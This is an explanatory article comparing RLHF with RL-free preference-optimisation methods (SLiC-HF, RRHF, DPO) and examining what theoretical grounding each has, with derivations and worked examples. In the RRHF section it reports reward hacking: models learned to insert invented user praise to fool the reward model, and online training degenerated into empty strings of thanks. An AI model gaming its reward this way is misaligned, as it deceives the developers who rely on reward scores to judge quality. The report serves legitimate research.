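# Do RL-free preference-optimisation methods lack the theoretical grounding of RLHF?

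## Background: learning from preferences with and without reinforcement learning

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers use people's comparisons between responses to steer what the model writes. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate model to predict which responses people will prefer, then uses reinforcement learning (RL) to train the language model to produce responses that score well on those predictions. Several newer methods, including sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), RRHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the RL and train the language model with a supervised loss. They are simpler and need less compute, but some researchers have doubted that their theory is as solid as RLHF's. The core of RLHF's theory is a statistical model of how people choose between responses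 and an optimisation problem with a one-line solution.

### Language models as policies

Given the text so far, a language model outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated this distribution over responses as a policy, the RL term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. The prompt is the situation and the response is the action. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights.

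A pretrained model continues text in ways that resemble its training corpus, which is often not what a user wants. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses written by people and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 training prompts for this step in building OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

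Demonstrations show the model good answers, but they don't show which of two plausible answers is better. People can supply that information by comparing answers. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The basic unit of data therefore became the preference pair $(y_w, y_l)$, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, with $y_w$ the one a labeller judged better.

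### The RLHF pipeline

InstructGPT is a good example of the full procedure. Ouyang and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and labellers ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. The data set covered 33,000 training prompts.

Next they trained a reward model on these comparisons. This network takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number, $r(x,y)$, which should be higher for responses that people like more. They built it by replacing the output layer of a fine-tuned language model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

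In the last step, RL, the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets the reward model's score for it, which ends the episode. Most implementations use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues first tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates on those samples. It clips the ratio of new to old probabilities so that moving the policy far in one round brings no extra benefit.

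RLHF became the standard because of its results. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Turning comparisons into rewards requires some assumption about how the two relate, and it has to be a probabilistic one, because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who wrote of the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952. Each object has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is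 the exponential of its reward, this becomes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function.

The running example is a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B is preferred to A, and A to C, with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, because both reward gaps are 1. B is preferred to C with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

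That last number could not have been different, because two reward differences determine all three pairwise probabilities among three responses. Fang and colleagues point out that, in general, $n$ objects have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters. Having fewer parameters lets a reward model predict comparisons nobody has made, but it also means that no set of scores can reproduce a circular preference, as in rock-paper-scissors.

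To fit the reward model, developers choose the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. Maximising that likelihood is the same as minimising

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that many labellers compare A with B, and B wins 73% of the time. A reward model that scores B above A by 1 has an average loss of about 0.58. One that scores B above A by 5 has a slightly lower loss when B wins, but its loss is about 5 when A wins, so its average loss is 1.35. The average loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds, $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, which is the true difference. The minority votes therefore determine the size of the gap, whereas the majority verdict alone would give only its direction.

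The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so rewards of 11, 12 and 10 would fit the same data exactly as well as 1, 2 and 0. Because the absolute level is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, the obvious goal would be to maximise it. In the example that means always answering B. In practice it is a bad goal, because the reward model is only an estimate, which the developers fitted to responses from a particular model, and a policy that moves far from those responses reaches text on which the scores may be worthless. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model:

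$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

RLHF averages this quantity over prompts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave further reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the outputs, and in their style tasks it was part of the goal, because they asked labellers only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

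The problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation in full. It takes three steps. Fix a prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. First, put both terms under one sum and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Then write $r(y)/\beta$ as $\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it into the denominator of the logarithm, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. These products do not sum to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes them one:

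$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Finally, substitute $\pi^*$ back in. The objective turns into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and any other policy scores lower by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. The argument holds for any reward function, true or estimated. It assumes that $\pi$ can be any distribution, which is not guaranteed for a neural network of fixed size.

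The best policy reweights the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward. For the running example, let the reference policy give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

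The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 3.78$, and dividing its entries by $Z$ gives the last column. The objective at the optimum is $\log Z \approx 1.33$. Leaving the reference policy unchanged scores 1.10. Always answering B earns the highest possible reward, 2, but a penalty of 1.20 reduces its score to 0.80, which is lower than the reference policy's.

In the table, A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.36, although people prefer A to C and its reward is positive. This happens because the optimal policy makes a response more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.33 here, and A's reward is lower. The optimal policy also does not match the preference probabilities. Between A and B alone, it would choose B about 62% of the time, while people choose B 73% of the time, because the reference policy favours A.

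The optimum is known, but computing it directly is impractical because $Z$ sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations in the style tasks, so the sum would have more than $10^{112}$ terms. Ordinary gradient descent also can't pass the reward's gradient directly back through the generated text, because tokens are discrete. RL avoids both obstacles by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely.

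In practice, PPO only approximates the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues stated the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2019 and used it to check their training. With a small model and a known reward, they estimated the optimal score by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, PPO was still well short of that score, though longer training closed most of the gap. For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text, to stop performance on standard language benchmarks from slipping. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the optimum of the objective without that term.

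### Why drop the reinforcement learning

Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimisation, but it is still demanding to run on large language models. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that must be held in memory together: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the expected reward to steady the updates. The policy also has to generate fresh text throughout training, which is slow. PPO can be hard to tune as well. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training. Ivison and colleagues, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 and lowered it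 to 0.0325 for their larger reward models, although they also found PPO fairly insensitive to the scale of the rewards. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted SLiC to human feedback and argued for it largely on practical grounds. They reported results competitive with PPO from a method that was easier to implement and tune and needed less computation.

An RL-free method trains on a fixed set of responses that already have preferences or rankings. At each step, it computes the current policy's probabilities for those responses, and a supervised loss raises the probabilities of the better responses relative to the worse ones. The policy generates no new text during training, and there is no value model. Some of these methods also have no reward model, while others use one to rank the responses beforehand. If the loss involves a reference policy, developers can compute its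 probabilities once and store them to save memory, as Lambert recommends in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

A method with neither a reward model nor fresh samples learns only from the responses in its data set. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, ran their RL stage on 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels, because the reward model could score whatever the policy wrote. The RLHF objective is an average over responses the policy itself would write, while a supervised loss on stored data is an average over responses that some other model, or a person, wrote earlier. Minimising the loss therefore does not obviously maximise the objective, although Lambert describes direct methods as solving the same objective as RLHF. The connection has to be proved for each RL-free loss, and the formula for $\pi^*$ is the natural place to start.

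## What the claim says, and the methods it was made about

The complaint that SLiC and RRHF lack theory goes back to *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, in which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed their own RL-free method. In the related-work section, they wrote that "SLiC and RRHF lack theoretical understanding", but gave no argument for this. In the rest of that sentence, they criticised DPO for not estimating its target policy as well as it could. Six of the paper's seven authors also wrote *SLiC-HF*, which came out earlier the same year, so the remark is largely an admission about their own work.

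Liu and colleagues went on to show that SLiC's loss is almost the loss of a support vector machine and that DPO's is the loss of logistic regression, both standard classifiers. This suggests that by a lack of theoretical understanding they meant that nobody had worked out what a method's loss estimates. They did not provide a similar analysis for RRHF.

Two other papers contain similar-sounding remarks about different methods. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) wrote that "little is known regarding theoretical foundations" of the methods used in practice, by which they meant RLHF, DPO and SLiC-HF. They acknowledged some earlier theory, including work on duelling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. That work bounds how much the learner loses by not always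 picking the best option, but in their view it doesn't address the practical setting of the three methods.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) discusses DPO, SLiC-HF and the method of Azar and colleagues, and concludes that "a comprehensive theoretical analysis remains open". Its abstract says much the same about RLHF's own KL-regularised objective. Neither paper mentions RRHF in these remarks.

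None of these 2023 papers contrasted a well-founded RLHF with unfounded alternatives. Liu and colleagues singled out SLiC and RRHF for lacking theoretical grounding, but compared them with DPO rather than RLHF. The two papers that discussed RLHF put it in much the same position as the other methods.

### SLiC-HF

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced SLiC for summarisation, question answering and similar tasks, before it was applied to human preferences. Training sets for these tasks usually have one target text per input. After supervised fine-tuning on them, a model's probabilities are often a poor guide to the quality of other texts. One symptom is that beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, can produce worse text when it searches more widely. SLiC generates several candidates for each input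 with the fine-tuned model, measures how similar each one is to the target, and trains the model further to make the more similar candidates more probable.

They tried four losses for this last step and compared them by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the target text. A simple pairwise ranking loss improved the fine-tuned model's score by 4.27%. Another loss, which maximises the expected similarity of the candidates and so closely resembles RLHF's goal of maximising expected reward, improved it by 3.47%, the least of the four. The differences were small, but they chose the ranking loss over one with an obvious link to expected reward because it did better on a benchmark.

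For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues kept the ranking loss because it was simple and suited pairwise data. They replaced similarity to a target with human preference, which gives

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(\bar{y} \mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero once the log-probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the other by the margin $\delta$, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The experiments used $\delta = 1$. In the running example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.3 has a hinge loss of about 1.51 on a pair in which B won. Training lowers the loss by raising B's probability and lowering A's until B is about 2.7 times as probable as A, after which the pair has no further effect.

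The second term is the cross-entropy loss of supervised fine-tuning on some target response $\bar{y}$, with weight $\lambda$. The target can be the human-written response from the fine-tuning data or the best of the model's own samples, and the choice made little difference. Zhao and colleagues added the term to keep the model near its starting point. They compared it to RLHF's KL penalty and noted that the new term needs no second copy of the weights, but they did not prove that it has the same effect.

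The hinge term uses raw log-probabilities, which are sums over tokens, so it depends heavily on response length. Suppose a model gives every token in two responses a probability of 0.5. A 20-token response then has a log-probability of about −13.9 and a 40-token response about −27.7. If labellers prefer the longer one, the hinge loss on that pair starts near 15, even though both responses have the same average log-probability per token.

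The pairs can be obtained in two ways. The direct variant trains directly on 64,000 human comparisons between summaries generated by other models. In the sample-and-rank variant, the fine-tuned model generates eight responses to each prompt, and a judge trained on the human comparisons decides which are better. The judge can be a ranking model, which compares two summaries at a time and picks one. It ranks the eight responses through a knockout tournament, and each of the seven matches supplies a pair. The judge can also be a reward model, which scores each summary separately. Zhao and colleagues then sampled pairs of a better and a worse summary based on these scores. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model was right 73.2% of the time and the reward model 71.3%.

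The direct variant's loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the human data contained too much text unlike what their model would write. Sample-and-rank, which avoids that mismatch, converged reliably.

Besides describing the practical savings and the experiments, Zhao and colleagues suggested two reasons why SLiC-HF might do better than PPO. One is that a ranking model avoids the noise from turning comparisons into single scores. The other is that SLiC-HF trains more stably because it doesn't need a value model, which has to estimate a summary's quality from its opening words. Both are plausible, but the paper contains no theorem about either, or about the policy that minimises the loss.

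### RRHF

RRHF also comes from summarisation research. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind the complaint, measured the problem that SLiC addresses in *BRIO*. When they compared the best and worst of several candidate summaries, as scored by ROUGE, BART, a widely used summarisation model, assigned the higher probability to the better one only 54.8% of the time. They then assumed that an ideal model would give better candidates higher probability, and trained with a loss on every wrongly ordered pair, which raised the figure to 79.6%. Their assumption fixes the probability of the target summary, the total probability of the other candidates and the order among those candidates, but not how that total is divided among them. Many distributions satisfy it, and it gives no reason to prefer one.

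Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, applied this idea to chat models. Each prompt comes with $k$ responses, which may be the model's own, another model's or a person's. A reward model or human labellers supply rewards $r_i$, of which training uses only the order. The model being trained then scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

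The loss is

$$L = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

The sum runs over all pairs in which response $j$ has the higher reward, so the six responses per prompt in the main experiments give 15 pairs. A pair contributes nothing if the response with the higher reward scores at least as high as the other. The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the response with the highest reward.

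BRIO's loss had a margin that grew with the distance between two summaries in the ranking. Yuan and colleagues removed it because they got good results without it and tuning it took time. They also tried weighting the ranking loss by 10 or 100, following BRIO, where 100 had worked best. The larger weights did worse in their early experiments, so they added the two terms without weighting.

Dividing by length removes the handicap that long responses face in SLiC-HF, but it also means that a response with a higher score isn't always more likely under the policy. Yuan and colleagues describe their idea as giving larger probabilities to better responses, but $p_i$ is the average log-probability per token, not the log-probability of the whole response. Take a 40-token response with a probability of 0.6 per token and a 20-token response with 0.5. The longer one has the higher score, −0.51 against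 −0.69, yet the model is about 700 times less likely to write it. BRIO normalises by length because this is standard practice when comparing generated texts. That is a fair reason for a heuristic, but it doesn't settle what distribution the training is supposed to produce.

The paper does offer some interpretation. With a single human-written response per prompt, RRHF reduces to supervised fine-tuning. The trained model can also serve as a reward model, since $p_i$ ranks responses, and it agreed with human labels 61.8% of the time, up from 45.1% before training. The nearest thing to a theoretical claim is that RRHF learns from best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Yuan and colleagues noticed that a trained model's average reward was close to the average for the best training response to each prompt, for example −1.02 against −0.95.

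The equation they give is a summary of their measurements, and it doesn't quite match them. As printed, its right-hand side is the average reward of the best single source of responses, but they observed the pattern for the best response to each prompt, whichever source it came from. The pattern also weakened when they repeated the procedure with the newly trained model as the source. After three rounds the model scored −0.94, while the best training responses averaged −0.65. They reported that the two figures stay close if the responses keep the text that later models had learned to add to fool the reward model, such as an invented user praising the answer. The equation is therefore a poor guide to real quality when models have learned to fool the reward model, which is when one would want a theory.

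### The evidence against PPO

Both papers relied on experiments. SLiC-HF compared a 770-million-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter PPO model on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. RRHF used 7-billion-parameter models and Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The two RRHF rows with average rewards differ in how the model sampled its training responses.

| Method | Measure | RL-free result | PPO result |
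|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | Human choices | 66% | 34% |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | Human choices | 56% | 44% (difference not significant) |
| RRHF, diverse beam search | Average reward | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| RRHF, top-p sampling | Average reward | −0.96 | −1.03 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search | Human choices, 48 ties | 27 wins | 25 wins |

The 66% is impressive for a small model with a simple loss, but some of it may have little to do with the loss. Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves but compared their summaries with published ones from an earlier project. Before any preference training, raters already preferred the summaries of SLiC-HF's starting model to those of the PPO project's starting model by 56% to 44%, also not a significant difference. SLiC-HF later achieved the same split with a reward model. The model that ranked SLiC-HF's training pairs had 11 billion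 parameters, while the reward model used for PPO had 6 billion. SLiC-HF's summaries were also four or five words longer on average, and at matched lengths the two methods did about equally well.

RRHF's rewards have a more basic weakness, because Yuan and colleagues used the same reward model to rank the training responses and to grade the results. That model agreed with the human labels only 68.5% of the time. The human comparison avoids this circularity and suggests that RRHF and PPO were about equal, but it covered only 100 pairs, and two raters agreed on only 57.7% of a shared set. Yuan and colleagues also took PPO's settings from an existing configuration for another model, so PPO might have done better with more careful tuning.

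Even flawless comparisons would not answer the complaint, because they would show only that one recipe matched PPO on one data set at one model size. A developer who wanted to change the data, the response length or the margin would still not know what policy the loss leads to, or when that policy stops being good.

One of RRHF's own experiments illustrates the danger. When the model wrote fresh responses during training, its average reward rose to 0.34, far above anything in the table, but the responses had become friendly, meaningless strings of thanks and offers of help. Yuan and colleagues then kept the same ranking loss but subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. The score fell to −0.86, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is under another language model, returned to an ordinary level. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version on TL;DR, where SLiC's loss scored higher than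 DPO's under the reward model used in training but lower under a separate language model.

The complaint is equally weak as evidence that the methods fail. SLiC-HF came out before DPO but never became popular. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to "a combination of luck and effectiveness", without mentioning a missing theory.

### Five meanings of "theoretical grounding"

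Asking whether a method has theoretical grounding can mean asking any of at least five different questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

The most familiar test of theoretical grounding is whether minimising the loss provably achieves a stated objective, such as expected reward with a KL penalty, under ideal conditions. RLHF passes almost by definition, because its RL stage optimises the objective directly, although PPO only approximates the optimum. DPO also passes, given some assumptions. Azar and colleagues proved that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy, and that both are special cases of a more general objective written in terms of preference probabilities. The SLiC-HF and RRHF papers start from the loss and offer no comparable proof.

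A loss can also be justified statistically, without being derived from a goal, if it is consistent, meaning that minimising it with unlimited data recovers the correct preference order. Consistency is harder to establish when labellers disagree, because the average loss is then lowest at a compromise between the majority and the minority. For the reward model's loss, that compromise is the true reward gap, as in the running example. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues worked out the compromise for their own losses. Liu and colleagues probably had this omission in mind, since they went on to address it for SLiC.

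Consistency presupposes a correct order to recover, which depends on a defensible model of preferences. RLHF and DPO both rest on Bradley-Terry, and much of the analysis by Azar and colleagues concerns what happens when it fits badly, such as when one response always wins and the reward gap would have to be infinite. SLiC-HF and RRHF state no model of how people choose, so they can't violate its assumptions, but they also don't specify what the trained policy should do when preferences are circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of probabilities to the responses agrees with all three comparisons. SLiC-HF can face this problem because its ranking model doesn't have to be consistent with a single score per response. RRHF avoids it when a reward model does the ranking, but then inherits whatever the reward model assumed.

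Xiong and colleagues proved bounds on how far a policy trained on finite data falls short of the optimum, given the number of comparisons and the policies that produced the responses. The bounds are for the KL-regularised objective and assume that the true reward is a linear function of known, bounded features. Xiong and colleagues also argued that existing methods reach the optimal policy only if the data cover the whole space of prompts and responses uniformly, which is very hard to arrange because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. This criticism applies to standard RLHF as well as to DPO. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, a 2025 paper on RL-free methods, points out that DPO's original derivation depends on assumptions about coverage that nobody had formalised. It treats both DPO and SLiC-HF as losses to minimise on a fixed set of preferences,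 and studies when the solution is a good policy.

A method could satisfy all of these demands and still behave badly in a real training run. The usual proofs assume that the policy can be any distribution and that training finds the minimum, but a network can represent only some distributions, and gradient descent follows a particular path through them that may not reach the minimum. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed how RLHF and DPO, which agree in the ideal case, differ when the models can't represent the target. A similar question had arisen in 2023 with the direct variant of SLiC-HF, whose loss fell as expected while its summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues used the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint, at which the summaries were only moderately longer.

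## How DPO is derived from the RLHF objective

RLHF turns comparisons into a reward function, then turns the reward function into a policy. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the ideal result of the second step. It can also be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the optimal policy, the reference policy and $\beta$, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used this rearrangement to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy.

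### From the optimal policy to a loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that the optimal policy makes more likely than the reference policy does, and negative for those it makes less likely. The second term contains the impractical sum $Z(x)$, but it has the same value for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this term cancels:

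$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\beta\rho^*), \qquad \rho^* = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

The only unknown on the right is now $\pi^*$, and developers can estimate it in the same way as they would fit a reward model. They put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and look for the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. This means minimising

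$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \rho_\theta)\big], \qquad \rho_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The log-ratio margin $\rho_\theta$ measures how much the policy has shifted towards the preferred response and away from the other, relative to the reference policy. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta\rho_\theta$ in place of the reward gap.

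The running example, with $\beta = 1$, confirms the algebra.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.33 | 0 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by $\beta \log Z = 1.33$. The margin of B over A is $0.67 - (-0.33) = 1$, the same as the true reward difference. A's margin over C is also 1, even though both lose probability to B, so a positive margin doesn't mean that the preferred response has become more probable.

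Training adjusts the policy to fit the choices. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every margin is zero and the predicted chance of B beating A is 50%. If B wins 73% of the comparisons, the average loss on this pair is lowest at a margin of 1, just as the reward model's loss was lowest at a reward gap of 1. At that margin, B is 1.63 times as probable as A under the trained policy, compared with 0.6 times under the reference policy.

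Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the general form of this relationship, drawing on a theorem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). If people prefer $y_w$ with probability $p$, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

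The exponent makes the policy very sensitive to $\beta$. A 73% majority multiplies the ratio by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, but by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

Chen and colleagues also pointed out that the expression for the reward difference follows from the KL-regularised objective alone. The Bradley-Terry model is used only afterwards, to convert that difference into a probability. They replaced Bradley-Terry with two existing models that allow labellers to declare a tie, and derived two new losses in the same way.

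### One optimal policy for each class of rewards

DPO can fit any preferences that an ordinary reward model can, even though its implicit rewards are constrained by the requirement that a policy's probabilities sum to one, while an ordinary reward function can take any values. The rewards 1, 2 and 0 in the example are not of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, because the corresponding values of $\pi$ would sum to 3.78.

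Rafailov and colleagues showed that this restriction loses no generality. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since $f(x)$ cancels in every comparison. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding $f(x)$ multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its normalising constant by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

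Each class also contains exactly one reward that has the implicit form. To find it, take any member and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$. The result satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1,$$

so the terms of the sum are the probabilities of a policy, and that policy is the optimal one for the whole class. In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0), (11, 12, 10) and (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33) all belong to one class, and only the last has the implicit form. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a class of rewards.

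The proof requires $\beta > 0$ and a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models normally meet the second condition because their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

### What the equivalence assumes

The DPO loss has a single minimum, the optimal RLHF policy for the true reward, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy family contains that policy, and the data compare all the relevant responses often enough to reveal the true preference probabilities. Training produces this policy if it finds the exact minimum.

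For any pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. Under Bradley-Terry, $\pi^*$ predicts the true probability for every pair, so no policy can have a lower loss. Any policy with the same loss must have the same margin on every pair, and these margins determine the whole policy because its probabilities must sum to one.

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, there is a true reward to recover, and the data identify differences in that reward. Without this assumption, DPO and RLHF can still agree, but in a weaker sense.

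The policy-family premise ensures that the family contains $\pi^*$. RLHF needs two similar premises, that its reward model can represent the true reward and that its policy can represent the optimum. If the family excludes $\pi^*$, DPO returns the policy in the family that best predicts the comparisons, which may not be the one that scores highest on the RLHF objective.

The data premise matters because the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data set. Suppose that labellers compare A with B but never see C, the worst response. A policy with probabilities of 0.038, 0.062 and 0.90 for A, B and C has the correct margin between A and B, so its DPO loss is as low as that of $\pi^*$. But because it gives C 90% of the time, it scores about −1.0 on the RLHF objective, compared with 1.33 for $\pi^*$ and 1.10 for the unchanged reference policy. Labellers don't have to compare every pair,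 but a chain of comparisons has to link all the responses. For example, comparing A with B and A with C also fixes the margin between B and C. No real data set links every possible text in this way, so in practice DPO relies on the network to generalise.

The theorem applies to a trained policy when training has minimised the loss exactly. A policy that has not reached the minimum can have quite different probabilities from the one the proof identifies. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, also analyse failures of the Bradley-Terry model separately from limited model capacity and finite data. This is useful because a larger network or more comparisons won't correct a wrong preference model.

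In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the derivation also requires the optimal RLHF policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. They claim that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this condition holds for all the data. The condition would fail if, for instance, the reference probabilities in the example were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The optimal RLHF policy would then still make A 1.84 times as probable as B, although people prefer B.

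But DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in this case. Its loss on the pair is lowest at a margin of 1, which again makes A 1.84 times as probable as B. Yang and colleagues' formula for the RLHF optimum gives the same margin, and the substitution into Bradley-Terry never requires B to be the more probable response. Their example does reveal a weakness of the KL-regularised objective when the reference policy is poor, which DPO inherits from RLHF. Their separate argument that DPO's gradient can become too weak to correct the order concerns exact minimisation.

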